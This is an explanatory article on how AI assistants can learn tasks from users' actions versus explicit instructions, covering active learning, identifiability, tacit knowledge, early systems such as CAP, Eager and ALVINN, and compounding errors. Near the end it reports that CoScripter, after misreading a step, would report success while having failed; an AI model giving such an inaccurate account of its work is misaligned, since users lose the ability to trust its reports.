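# Learning by watching or by being told: can an AI assistant infer how a task works from its users' actions?

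## Watching, being shown and being told

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of someone else doing it. An AI assistant that works on a computer can learn this way from a record of what its user clicked and typed, or it can follow a written procedure. Researchers have tried learning from users' actions since the early 1990s, when a calendar assistant learned some of its users' scheduling habits by watching them. The screen-recording systems of 2026 attempt the same thing on a much larger scale. It is still unsettled how much of a task's structure (its steps, goals, conditions and exceptions) a system can recover from actions alone, and how much a person still has to explain.

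Suppose a clerk pays a company's small invoices herself and sends any above $5,000 to a manager. Every amount from $0 to $10,000 is equally likely. An AI assistant has to take over the job, but nobody has told it about the $5,000 limit.

Suppose the assistant gets a month of the clerk's screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. This is a *trace*, a record of what someone did without intending to teach. A *demonstration* is any performance of a task from which a system learns, so the trace becomes one as soon as the assistant learns from it. If the clerk performs the task for the assistant's benefit and chooses her invoices accordingly, she is giving a *teaching demonstration*. If she explains what she is doing and why as she goes, it is a *narrated demonstration*. An *explicit instruction* is a rule, procedure or goal stated in words, such as "send anything over $5,000 to the manager".

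### States, actions and policies

A *state*, s, is the situation at one moment, such as the invoice on the screen with its amount, supplier and date. An *action*, a, is what the person does in that state, such as paying the invoice or sending it on. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A set of demonstrations is a collection of trajectories or, more simply, of state-action pairs.

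A *policy*, π, maps each situation to an action. The clerk's policy is π(s) = pay if the amount is $5,000 or less, otherwise send. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define imitation learning as trying to approximate an expert's policy from data about the expert's behaviour. Their version of a policy gives a probability for each action instead of a single action, which suits real clerks because they are not perfectly consistent. They also distinguish data that include the actions from data that contain only the sequence of states. A silent video of the clerk's screen, with no log of her clicks, would contain only states, so the learner would have to work out what she did before it could learn when she does it.

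The simplest way to get a policy is *behavioural cloning*, which uses supervised learning to predict the person's action from the state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives one other main approach. The learner first infers a *reward function*, R(s, a), a numerical statement of what the person is trying to achieve, and then computes a policy that scores well on it. For the clerk, R might add a little for every bill paid on time and subtract a lot for every fraudulent one. Inferring R from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the two approaches as learning "how" an expert does a task and learning "why".

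### Four things a watcher might learn

The least a system can learn by watching is to repeat the user's steps, as a macro recorder does. If a user records a macro while opening an invoice from Harlow Paper, clicking "pay" and closing the window, running the macro tomorrow will pay Harlow Paper again.

The assistant should pay tomorrow's invoice, from a different supplier and for a different amount, so it has to work out which parts of the recording were specific to that day and which belong to the task. Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations*, call this generalisation a central challenge of programming by demonstration, in which people automate a task by demonstrating it to the computer. They write that demonstrations make clear what the user does, but not why she does it or how she would want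 it done in other circumstances.

The reason for an action is harder to infer. The clerk may refer large invoices to her manager to guard against fraud, or because the manager needs to keep an eye on the cash. Her clicks are the same either way. The reason matters when the manager goes on holiday, because any senior colleague could check for fraud, but only someone who knows the bank balance could decide whether the company can afford the bill this week.

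Learners also differ in how readily they skip steps to get to a goal. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (Kumar, 2026) recounts an experiment by Horner and Whiten in which an adult performed a simple task that included some arbitrary actions. Children copied the arbitrary actions faithfully, while chimpanzees skipped them and went straight for the goal. In an office, skipping steps can be a mistake, because many steps that look pointless may be necessary. If a clerk saves a second copy of every invoice in another folder, the reason may be an old habit or an auditors' requirement, and the trace looks the same in both cases.

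Conditions and exceptions are the hardest parts of a task to infer from a trace. The $5,000 threshold is a condition. An exception would be that the clerk always pays the electricity bill, whatever the amount. It would appear in the trace as perhaps one unusual click a month, with no explanation.

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, tested language models on rules of this kind. In their text game, a warrior must work out which weapon defeats which guardian from accounts of earlier adventures. In one version, the guardian's class determines the size of the weapon, but a chirurgeon always requires one particular weapon, whatever its class. This rule has the same structure as the electricity bill. The accounts always contained enough information to work out the rule. Across all eight of the game's tasks, human players still beat the strongest model by 13% on average on a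 measure of efficient success, and by 30% on putting the rule into words. However, only seven people took part, and the models included small ones such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the best systems.

### Finding the $5,000 line

In the easiest case for an assistant that learns by watching, the clerk never makes a mistake and the assistant already knows that she uses a single cut-off amount. It only has to find the number.

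If the assistant can only watch, it learns that the cut-off lies between the largest invoice the clerk has paid and the smallest she has sent on. After n random invoices, the nearest amount on each side of the cut-off is about 10,000/n dollars away on average. The expected gap between those two amounts is therefore about 20,000/n dollars, twice the average gap between neighbouring amounts. To narrow it to $100, the assistant needs to see roughly 200 invoices.

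An assistant that can ask questions does far better. It asks whether the clerk would pay a particular amount, and each answer rules out half of the remaining range. It would ask about $5,000 (yes), $7,500 (no), $6,250 (no), $5,625, $5,312, $5,156 and $5,078. After seven questions, the gap is 10,000/2⁷, or about $78.

The clerk could also show the assistant two invoices, one for $4,950 that she pays and one for $5,050 that she sends on. The assistant could then infer that the cutoff lies somewhere between those amounts. Or she could state the rule in one sentence, which would give the exact cutoff.

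| Remaining gap | Random invoices watched | Yes-or-no questions | Invoices chosen by the clerk | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 200 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| $10 | 2,000 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| $1 | 20,000 | 14 | 2 | 1 |

Learning from whatever examples arrive is *passive learning*, and learning by choosing which cases to ask about is *active learning*. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, shows that to learn any threshold on a line with an error rate below ε, a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε random examples, while an active learner needs on the order of log(1/ε) answers. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, consider the same problem and add a teacher, who must already know the threshold but needs only two examples to teach it, however small the error has to be.

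Asking has less of an advantage over watching when exceptions are rare. Suppose the clerk pays every invoice except those from one supplier out of a hundred, each of which sends 1% of the invoices. A question about any one supplier's invoice rules out only that supplier, so the assistant has to ask about 50 of them to have an even chance of finding the right one. Watching random invoices gives an even chance after 69, which is not much worse. Dasgupta proves more generally, using narrow intervals on a line, that active learning does not help at all in finding special cases when they make up a small enough share of the data. Exceptions usually do make up a small share. The clerk can still explain the exception in one sentence, and the assistant could prompt her by asking whether there are any exceptions, but it would then be asking for an explicit instruction rather than a verdict on one invoice.

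Wrong answers can also undo the advantage of asking. If the clerk answers the first question wrongly, the halving procedure discards the half that contains the true cut-off and never returns to it. Yinglun Zhu (2023) notes in *Interactive Machine Learning* that the exponential savings typically appear only for fairly simple rules and under favourable noise conditions, and that asking has no advantage over watching when the answers are noisy enough.

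A less idealised learner than this can also learn more from one sentence than from hundreds of examples. In *MatheMagic*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) gave language models arithmetic problems with altered rules, such as adding five to every result. With a description of the rule and no examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 81.7% right. With 512 examples and no description it got 51.3%, and about 20% of the answers would have been right under ordinary arithmetic anyway. GPT-5, a stronger model, reached 73.7% from eight examples alone and 87.7% from 512. So better learners get much more out of examples, though they still need a fair number of them. Kumar points out that human adults can often do a new task correctly on the first attempt after only verbal or written directions, while macaques often need many practice trials to learn even a simple association.

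### What more watching cannot fix

So far, the watcher's problem has been that it learns slowly, and an office that handles enough invoices will solve that. But there are some things the watcher can't learn however many invoices it sees.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) uses the econometric distinction between statistical imprecision, which comes from having only a sample, and identification problems, which persist "when sample size grows without bound". A rule is *identifiable* if it is the only one consistent with the data and the learner's assumptions.

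If no invoice between $4,000 and $6,000 ever arrives, the assistant sees the clerk pay everything up to $4,000 and send on everything from $6,000. Any cut-off in between fits what it has seen, whether it has watched 200 invoices or two million. If it guesses the midpoint it will be right, but only by luck, since a company with a limit of $4,200 would have produced the same record. Asking helps only if the assistant may make up a case ("what if one came in for $5,200?"), because there are no real invoices in the gap to ask about.

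As long as no invoices between $4,000 and $6,000 arrive, all the candidate rules make the same decisions, and each has zero error by the usual definition, the share of incoming cases that a rule gets wrong. The rules can disagree once a supplier raises its prices and such an invoice comes in. Manski's recommendation for public policy, to report the range that the data support rather than a single number that they don't, applies rather well here. An assistant that keeps the range "somewhere between $4,000 and $6,000" can refer the first $5,200 invoice to a person, while one that has settled on a single number will apply it without any sign of doubt.

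The other failure is worse because the data has no visible gap. Suppose every large invoice comes from a new supplier, and every small one from a supplier the company has used for years. The rules "send it to the manager if it is over $5,000" and "send it to the manager if the supplier is new" then agree on every invoice the assistant has seen. If a long-standing supplier later bills for $8,000, the assistant would send the invoice to the manager under the first rule and pay it under the second.

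Manski quotes John Stuart Mill's observation that accounting for all the known facts is a condition "sometimes fulfilled tolerably well by two conflicting hypotheses". We can't choose between the two rules here by preferring the simpler one, because they are about equally simple. Manski also knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

Robots have the same problem. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to handle a cup that sits next to a bowl. The person knows that only the cup matters, but the robot may learn to track the bowl instead, or to guess the cup's position from the bowl's. In a simplified linear version of the problem, infinitely many policies fit the demonstrations. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot controller that could match part of its training target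 by copying its own input. This shortcut solved the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of extra data would have removed it.

If the rules overlap only partly, the data contain some cases on which they disagree. *CUPID* (2025) reports on a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally if not. In the demonstrations, each motion usually appeared with a particular background colour. The first policy trained on them succeeded 44% of the time. With a white background, it often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell. After the researchers found the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, success rose to 84%. They could not have rebalanced the data this way if the colour had matched the motion every time.

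When the two rules overlap perfectly, telling them apart requires a case where they give different answers. Zheng and colleagues built their game around this requirement, and its demonstrations include pairs in which only one of the guardian's two attributes changes. The clerk's assistant could separate the rules by seeing a single $8,000 invoice from an old supplier, or by asking about one. A clerk who was teaching on purpose might think to include such an invoice, but a trace of the clerk's work will contain one only if it came in.

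### What people cannot put into words

Telling has these advantages only if the clerk can explain what she does. She probably can when the rule is a fixed limit of $5,000, but a great deal of work is harder to put into words.

People often give vague or incomplete instructions. Li and colleagues asked 58 people how they would tell a phone assistant to do everyday tasks that varied with the circumstances, such as playing different music at different times of day. Of those who gave instructions without seeing an app screen, 33% used unclear conditions, such as "if it is daytime", compared with 9% of those who could see a screen with the relevant information. In addition, 18% of the descriptions didn't say what to do when a condition wasn't met, even though the task required it. Experts also leave things out of their accounts. In principle, follow-up questions, such as what counts as daytime,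 can fix these faults.

In *Tacit Knowing*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote that there are things we know but cannot tell. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and can ride perfectly well with a completely wrong theory of it. Polanyi extends the point from bodily skills to judgement. Doctors learn to recognise a disease at the bedside, and textbook lists of symptoms are no use to them until they have. He also cites experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They learned to anticipate the shock but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones signalled it, so their behaviour was a better guide to what they had learned than their answers were.

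People disagree about how much of this knowledge could be put into words with enough effort. Polanyi grants that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but insists that these studies are always incomplete. Haridimos Tsoukas, writing on management, holds that tacit knowledge is essentially ineffable, and rejects the popular idea that it is explicit knowledge not yet put into words. For an assistant, the practical difference is between knowledge the clerk could state but hasn't, such as the $5,000 limit, and knowledge she can't state. Her sense that an invoice "looks wrong" may be the second kind, in which case no amount of questioning will turn it into a rule.

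This is why people want systems that learn by watching. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* quotes Polanyi's description of an apprentice who learns a craft by observing and copying a master. Without noticing, the apprentice picks up even rules that the master follows but could not state. Behavioural cloning is attractive for the same reason, since it learns from the clerk's decisions without her having to explain them. Zhu and colleagues make a related point about teaching, that a person who cannot write down the rule she uses may still be able to pick out very good examples of it.

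But Polanyi did not think that watching is enough to learn the rule. He answered the objection that we plainly do teach skills by saying that the pupil has to discover, by his own intelligent effort, something the teacher was unable to tell him. A machine may not discover the same thing, as the cup and the bowl show. What the pupil sees also has to contain the clue. Polanyi mentions the spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of the man walking about. If the clerk spots a forged invoice because of something she heard on the telephone, a month of her screenshots will show that she didn't pay it, but not why.

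## A calendar assistant that learned its users' scheduling rules

In June 1991, a secretary at Carnegie Mellon University began managing a faculty member's calendar with a program called CAP (Calendar Apprentice). CAP recorded the meetings she entered and learned to suggest details of new ones, such as the length, place and day of the week. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) reports on about five user-years of CAP's use. This was the first long field test of an assistant that learned from routine use.

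Scheduling habits vary from person to person. One professor sees students for an hour and another for twenty minutes, and neither habit appears in a manual. Maes and Kozierok, who built a similar assistant at MIT, objected in *Learning Interface Agents* (1993) to both of the usual ways of getting such knowledge into a program. Users could write the rules themselves, but then they had to notice when a rule would help, state it in an abstract language and revise it whenever their habits changed. Or an engineer could build in knowledge about the application and its users, which took a huge amount of work and left the program unable to adapt. Learning from the user's actions promised to avoid both sets of problems.

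CAP's users scheduled meetings as they normally would, without giving demonstrations to teach it. When CAP suggested a value, they accepted it or entered a different one. Each finished calendar entry was therefore an example to learn from, with the user's choice counted as the right answer.

### From 180 meetings to a list of rules

At night, CAP used ID3, a well-known learning method, to build a decision tree from the 180 most recent meetings for each detail it had to predict. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. In a tree for predicting the length of a meeting, the first question might be whether the attendee is a student, and the next whether anyone else is coming.

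ID3 starts with the question that removes the most uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of meetings with the i-th outcome. Suppose six of twelve past meetings lasted 30 minutes and six lasted an hour. The entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Now suppose six of the twelve were with students, and five of those lasted an hour, while only one of the other six did. The entropy within each group is −(5/6) log₂(5/6) − (1/6) log₂(1/6), or about 0.65 bits, so knowing whether a meeting is with students removes about 0.35 bits of uncertainty. If mornings and afternoons each had three short meetings and three long ones, knowing the time of day would remove none. ID3 would put the question about students first, then repeat the calculation within each group.

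CAP turned each path through the finished tree into a rule. One rule might be "if the attendee is a student, nobody else is coming, and it is a Tuesday, suggest 60 minutes". The Tuesday condition could easily reflect a coincidence, because only a few of the 180 meetings end up on any one path. CAP therefore pruned its rules by removing conditions that did not improve their accuracy.

CAP then ranked the rules by their accuracy on later meetings. A tree with enough questions can fit almost any 180 meetings, so a good fit to those meetings is weak evidence that its rules will hold for later ones. A rule that had been right 19 times out of 20 since CAP learned it would rank above one that had been right 12 times out of 20, even if both had fitted the original meetings perfectly.

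The result was a list of conditions that a person could read. The rules did not include reasons. If a professor gives students an hour because research problems take that long to discuss, a student who only needs a signature should get five minutes, but an assistant following the rule would still suggest an hour.

### Right about half the time

On average, 47% of CAP's suggestions matched what the user chose, compared with 24% for always suggesting the most common value. That accuracy is good enough for filling in a box on a form, where the user can quickly notice and correct a wrong suggestion, but it would be far too low for sending out invitations without asking.

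Some of the rules were much better than others, though. In one list of 52 rules that Mitchell and colleagues examined, the top-ranked rule alone covered 33% of later meetings, with 95% accuracy. Using all 52 rules lowered the accuracy to 67%. If the full list made a suggestion for every meeting, it was right for only about 53% of the meetings that the top rule didn't cover. CAP's ranking therefore helped show which of its suggestions were more reliable.

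Blum (1997), in *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, tried two other learning methods on the same calendars, and both were faster and more accurate than CAP's decision trees. In the basic form of Weighted-Majority, many simple predictors vote on each case, and a predictor that votes wrongly loses half its weight. The weights change after every meeting, so the program doesn't have to rebuild anything overnight.

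CAP's worst periods came at the boundaries between semesters, when timetables change. Blum also explored this problem, which machine learning researchers call concept drift. Suppose a seminar has met on Mondays for ten weeks. In the basic version of Weighted-Majority, a predictor that always voted for Thursday has lost half its weight ten times, so it has 1/1,024 of the weight of one that voted for Monday. If the seminar moves to Thursdays, their weights will take another ten weeks to become equal. A method that discounted older meetings faster would adapt sooner, but it would also overreact when a holiday moved the seminar for one week, because a single Thursday meeting looks the same in the calendar whether the change is temporary or permanent.

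Mitchell and colleagues set out four conditions for this kind of learning to succeed, and two of them directly affect what a system can learn by watching. One is that the system must have access to the information the user bases the decision on. If a professor keeps a meeting short because a grant application is due that evening, and the deadline isn't in the calendar, CAP can't learn the rule. Blum's methods would have had the same problem. More meetings wouldn't help, just as more invoices don't help when the clerk's decision depends on a telephone call.

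Habits must also last longer than the system takes to learn them. A weekly seminar in a fifteen-week semester produces at most fifteen examples. If the assistant needs eight of them, its knowledge is useful only for the last seven weeks. CAP's window of 180 meetings made this worse for people with few meetings. At ten meetings a week, the window covers eighteen weeks, so nine weeks into a new semester half of the examples would still come from the old one. The secretary probably had the new timetable before the semester began and could have passed on the change in a sentence.

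### Eager: learning a loop from two rounds

CAP looked for habits that lasted months. At Apple, Allen Cypher was trying to catch repetitive jobs while the user was still doing them. His program, Eager (Cypher, 1991), ran in the background of HyperCard, Apple's software for building stacks of on-screen cards. If someone was copying the subject line of every message in a stack into a numbered list, Eager would try to notice after a couple of messages and offer to do the rest.

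Eager compared each new action with earlier ones, looking for the same type of command applied to objects that formed a pattern, such as Tuesday and Wednesday, or the last word on line 4 of card 2 and the last word on line 4 of card 3. When it found such a pair, it treated the later action as the start of a loop's second round, and everything from the earlier action until then as the first. It then checked each further action against its counterpart in the first round. If they all matched, an icon appeared and Eager highlighted in green whatever it predicted the user would select next. The user could keep working and see whether the green items were right, or click on the icon to have Eager write and run a program to finish the job.

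Eager could manage with only two rounds of examples because Cypher had built in so many assumptions and facts. It considered only loops, and it had information about the order of the weekdays and which cards belonged to which stack. It treated the numbers 50, 72 and 91 as steps of 20 with a little human imprecision. In one example, a user selected words 2 to 3 on one card and words 2 to 5 on the next. HyperCard also reported that the first line had three words and the second had five, so Eager could work out that the user wanted everything from the second word to the last.

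Cypher gave seven people three repetitive tasks each, without telling them anything about Eager. They did 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager found the pattern in all 17, even when people changed their method partway through or made small mistakes and corrected them. Six of the seven ended up using it, and the seventh did everything by hand.

Yet all seven people were uncomfortable when Eager took over. Cypher responded by having it save a copy of anything it was about to change, and by adding a mode in which it asked for approval before each action. The green highlighting was supposed to let people check the program before trusting it, but three of the seven clicked on the icon as soon as it appeared, without following the highlighting.

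Eager's success rate also depended on the kinds of steps it left out. It could not learn conditionals, which are steps that the user takes only in some cases. When an action did not match its counterpart in the previous round, Eager ruled out a loop, even though there might have been one with a branch or a step that only the user could decide. Cypher gives the example of a user who goes through a list of names and removes former friends. If Eager had allowed for these possibilities, many more patterns would have fitted any two rounds. The clerk's $5,000 limit is a branch of this kind, and Eager could not detect it from two small invoices in a row.

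Even a simple loop has one condition, which is when to stop. If a user deletes the first two documents in a folder, they may want to delete everything in that folder or everything on the disk. The actions so far are the same in both cases, and highlighting the third document in green doesn't show which one the user wants. Eager stopped at the end of the smallest container, such as the folder. This rule was a sensible guess by its designer, not something Eager learned from the user. Cypher thought it would be reasonable to ask the user whether to go on.

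Another program of the time, David Maulsby's Metamouse, did infer conditionals in a simple drawing application, but users had to mark where an example began, answer questions about how to generalise some of the steps, and approve or reject each action. Eager's users never had to answer questions. Among these programs, the ones designed to learn more of a task's structure needed more instruction from their users.

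### Acting only when confident

Maes and Kozierok approached the problem of control differently, by letting users decide how sure a program had to be before it acted. They built one assistant for email and one for a calendar. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes the calendar assistant in detail.

Their assistants used *memory-based learning*: they stored every situation together with what the user had done in it, and compared each new situation with the stored ones. CAP, by contrast, turned past cases into rules. The calendar assistant described a situation by 32 features, which the programmers had chosen by hand. These features covered the meeting itself, any conflicting meetings and the user's schedule that day and week. A feature was given more weight if its current value had been associated with particular actions in the past. For example,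 if a user nearly always files messages from one mailing list in the same folder, the sender of a message from that list gets a large weight.

When an invitation arrived, the assistant found the five most similar past situations. Each counted as a vote for the action the user had taken, weighted by 1/d, where d is its distance from the new situation. Suppose the user accepted in four of the five, at distances of 2, 3, 5 and 6, and declined in the fifth, at a distance of 4. "Accept" scores 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 1.2 and "decline" scores 1/4, so the assistant predicts that the user will accept.

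It also calculated a confidence in the prediction:

confidence = (1 − (d_pred / n_pred) / (d_other / n_other)) × (n_total / 5)

Here d_pred is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and n_pred is how many of the five cases have that action and lie within a maximum distance. d_other and n_other are the same quantities for cases with a different action, and n_total is n_pred plus n_other. If all five cases lie within the maximum distance, the example gives (1 − (2/4) / (4/1)) × 5/5 = 0.875. Suppose instead that the assistant has seen few similar invitations, so only two cases lie within the maximum distance, an acceptance at a distance of 2 and a refusal at a distance of 4. It still predicts acceptance, but its confidence falls to (1 − 2/4) × 2/5 = 0.2.

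The user set two thresholds for this number. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the assistant made a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and listed the action in a report the user could inspect later. Below both, it left the user alone. Users could set different thresholds for different actions, such as a higher "do-it" threshold for those that were hard to reverse.

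A user has good reason to want this. Let c be the trouble a question causes the user, and C the trouble a mistaken action causes. If the assistant is right with probability p, acting without asking causes (1 − p)C of trouble on average, which is less than c only when p is greater than 1 − c/C. If a mistake takes twenty times as much effort to fix as a question takes to answer, p has to be above 95%, and CAP's best rule would have fallen just short of that. If a mistake causes a thousand times as much trouble as a question, p has to be above 99.9%.

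The assistants' confidence scores were not probabilities, so a score of 0.875 did not mean they were right 87.5% of the time. Kozierok and Maes intended to show users a graph of right and wrong past predictions at each confidence level, to help them choose sensible thresholds. The assistants could also explain a prediction by showing the past cases it was based on. Both features give users good reasons to trust a program gradually, and Maes and Kozierok argued that people would be more comfortable with an assistant whose abilities grew as they watched.

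### What the user still had to say

Besides watching users, these assistants learned from what users told them. After a wrong prediction, the calendar assistant explained its reasoning and let the user say whether it had given too much or too little weight to something, such as the topic or the person who called the meeting. If the user accepted an invitation that the assistant had expected them to decline, and said that the person who called the meeting was the reason, the assistant raised that person's rating. The user had to supply the reason because the trace showed only that they had accepted.

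Users could also teach the email assistant with made-up examples. To have it save all messages from one person in a particular folder, a user created a message that was blank except for the sender and dragged it to the folder. The assistant treated the blank fields as matching anything, so, unlike the robot with the cup and the bowl, it didn't have to guess which details mattered. By leaving the subject line blank, the user effectively told the assistant that the subject didn't matter, which made the demonstration very close to an explicit instruction.

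Kozierok and Maes also wanted to add what they called "learning by being told". For example, because university schedules change so often, they planned to let users tell the assistant that part of their recent behaviour would be a poorer guide to the future. This would have helped with the problem CAP had at the start of each semester.

The evidence that these assistants worked is weaker than the evidence for CAP. Kozierok and Maes tested seven calendar assistants on an imaginary research group of a professor, her director and six students. They gave each person a regular schedule and preferred meeting times, based mostly on real people, and chose that person's responses to fit. All seven assistants learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. But the researchers had chosen both the habits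 and the features available to the assistants, so the test provided little evidence about decisions that depend on something outside the calendar. Maes and Kozierok expected the assistants to learn more slowly from real users, who are inconsistent.

### Why the approach stalled

CAP, Eager and the MIT assistants drew on about fifteen years of earlier work. David C. Smith's Pygmalion, from 1975, is usually considered the starting point for programming by demonstration. *LEAP* (Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg, 1985) described a "learning apprentice" that watched engineers design computer chips. Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins, in *A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85*, counted such apprentices among the most active areas of machine learning at that year's main international AI conference. LEAP had a theory of how circuits work, so when an engineer did something new, it could work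 out why the step was correct and turn that single example into a general rule. Nobody has a comparable theory of a professor's calendar, so CAP had to find its rules in the statistics of past meetings.

More than twenty years later, Tessa Lau, an IBM researcher who had worked on three programming by demonstration (PBD) systems, concluded that the field had produced plenty of papers but no widely used product. In *Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008), she puts most of the blame on usability. Few users will give more than a handful of examples, so the system has to guess correctly from very little, and her systems coped badly when they guessed wrong.

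One of them, SMARTedit, learned text-editing jobs by keeping only the programs that fitted the user's examples. If the user made one mistake while demonstrating, no program was left and they had to start again. The halving procedure for finding the clerk's limit has the same weakness. Another, Sheepdog, learned from recordings of experts repairing the network settings of Windows computers. When it got something wrong, someone had to record another repair and retrain the whole model, because there was no way to correct just the faulty step.

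Sheepdog was intended for system administrators, who worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. The only way to find out what a learned procedure would do was to run it. Lau points out that 99% accuracy isn't good enough when the other 1% can be destructive, and the threshold calculation leads to the same conclusion. The third system, CoScripter, automated tasks on the web, and a single misread step could make it go wrong. It would then report success, and few users watched closely enough to notice that it had failed.

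Automation also had to be worth the trouble of starting the system, teaching it and keeping an eye on it. SMARTedit's users felt they could make quick edits faster by hand, and some CoScripter users complained that finding the right script took longer than doing the task. This leaves automation useful mainly for long, tedious jobs, a smaller market than the researchers had hoped for.

Ordinary software was a further obstacle because it gave a learning program little to observe. In *Domain-Independent Programming by Demonstration in Existing Applications*, Paynter and Witten describe Familiar, which extended Eager's approach to everyday Macintosh programs. Familiar could learn a simple conditional rule. In one task, a user sorted files into one folder for word-processor documents and another for spreadsheets. After three examples, Familiar first predicted that the user would create a new folder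 every time, then tried to put a word-processor document in the spreadsheet folder. Once the user demonstrated the right folder, Familiar linked each file's type to its destination and sorted the remaining files correctly.

Familiar could only do this because it could get each file's type from the Macintosh. Many programs provided far less information. Netscape Navigator, a popular web browser, didn't record clicks on links, and one version of Microsoft Word disabled the mouse during recording. Most programs couldn't record the user's actions at all. Researchers therefore tended to test their ideas in their own software, and Paynter and Witten doubted that people would give up programs they knew for an unproven prototype. Mitchell and colleagues' condition about visibility also applied to individual clicks. Today's recorders of office work largely avoid this problem by capturing the screen.

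Later systems made more use of language. CoScripter wrote out what it had recorded as a list of steps in near-plain English, so that users could read the steps before running them and change one by editing the text. Lau says this was meant to earn users' trust. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2011), in *PTIME*, describe a calendar assistant that learned its user's scheduling preferences unobtrusively, as CAP had, but let the user state the requirements for each new meeting.

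## Copying actions, from steering a car to using software

When CAP suggested the wrong length for a meeting, the user corrected it, and the mistake had no effect on the next suggestion. An assistant that does a whole task by itself has nobody to correct it. Each of its actions changes what it sees next, so one mistake can put it in a situation that no one demonstrated. Researchers ran into this problem early, when they tried to teach a van to drive.

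### A van that learned from its driver

Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained a small neural network to steer a vehicle using simulated pictures of roads. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a human driver. Someone drove a converted Chevy van at about 4 miles an hour for about five minutes. The network received the current camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and was trained to output the driver's steering direction at that moment. It could then drive the van at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, even on parts of the road it had never seen.

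This is behavioural cloning. In its usual modern form, the learner looks for the policy π that minimises the logarithmic loss:

L(π) = −Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the policy gives to the action the person took in situation i. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Cloning suits skills that are hard to put into words. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. ALVINN's network learned on its own to steer by the painted lines on multi-lane roads and by the road's edges on single-lane roads. With conventional methods, a programmer would have had to choose these features and write a detector for each.

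But the network learned only to follow the road. It drove for up to half a mile, until it came to a dead end or a difficult intersection. Which way to turn depends on where the driver is going, which the camera image doesn't show. Pomerleau planned to add a map and give the system a destination. Later researchers instead tried to infer drivers' goals from their routes.

The demonstrations had another gap. The driver was good enough to stay in the middle of the road, so they never showed how to get back there. Pomerleau shifted and rotated each camera image in software, by up to 1.25 metres and 6 degrees, to make 14 more images in which the van seemed to be out of position. For each one, he calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. So 14 of every 15 training examples showed situations the driver had never been in, and the correct steering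 for them came partly from Pomerleau's geometry.

A long straight stretch at the end of a lesson could also undo the network's training on bends. Pomerleau kept a store of 200 examples, and each new example replaced an old one with a similar steering direction, so that examples from a straight road couldn't replace all the examples of bends. CAP used a window of the 180 latest meetings, without a similar safeguard.

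Neither remedy is easy to apply to office work. You can work out from a road's geometry how to steer back to the middle, but an assistant has no comparable way to work out what a clerk would do after opening the wrong supplier's record.

### Why one slip can ruin a long task

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why cloning can get much worse as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has T steps, and each wrong step adds 1 to the total loss. In situations the expert visits, the cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step.

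If every slip affected only its own step, the expected cost would be εT. In the worst case, the first slip takes the learner somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong too. A first slip at step t then costs T − t + 1, and the chance that the first slip comes at step t is at most ε. Adding this up over all the steps gives:

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

This is at most εT², the bound that Ross and colleagues use. They also point to problems in which the cost does grow with the square of T.

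For a 50-step office task with a 1% error rate per step, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The expected number of wrong steps is 0.5 under the linear formula and at most 25 under the quadratic bound.

| Steps | Chance of a flawless run | Wrong steps if slips stay separate (εT) | Wrong steps if one slip ruins the rest | Upper bound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
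| 50 | 60.5% | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

The bound of 25 is loose. About 40% of the 50-step runs contain a slip. If a slip ruins every later step, those runs lose about 28 steps each, an average of 10.9 across all runs. That is more than twenty times the linear figure. Real office tasks fall between these two figures, because a misspelt word in a note does no further harm, but if the assistant opens the wrong supplier's record, everything it enters afterwards is misplaced.

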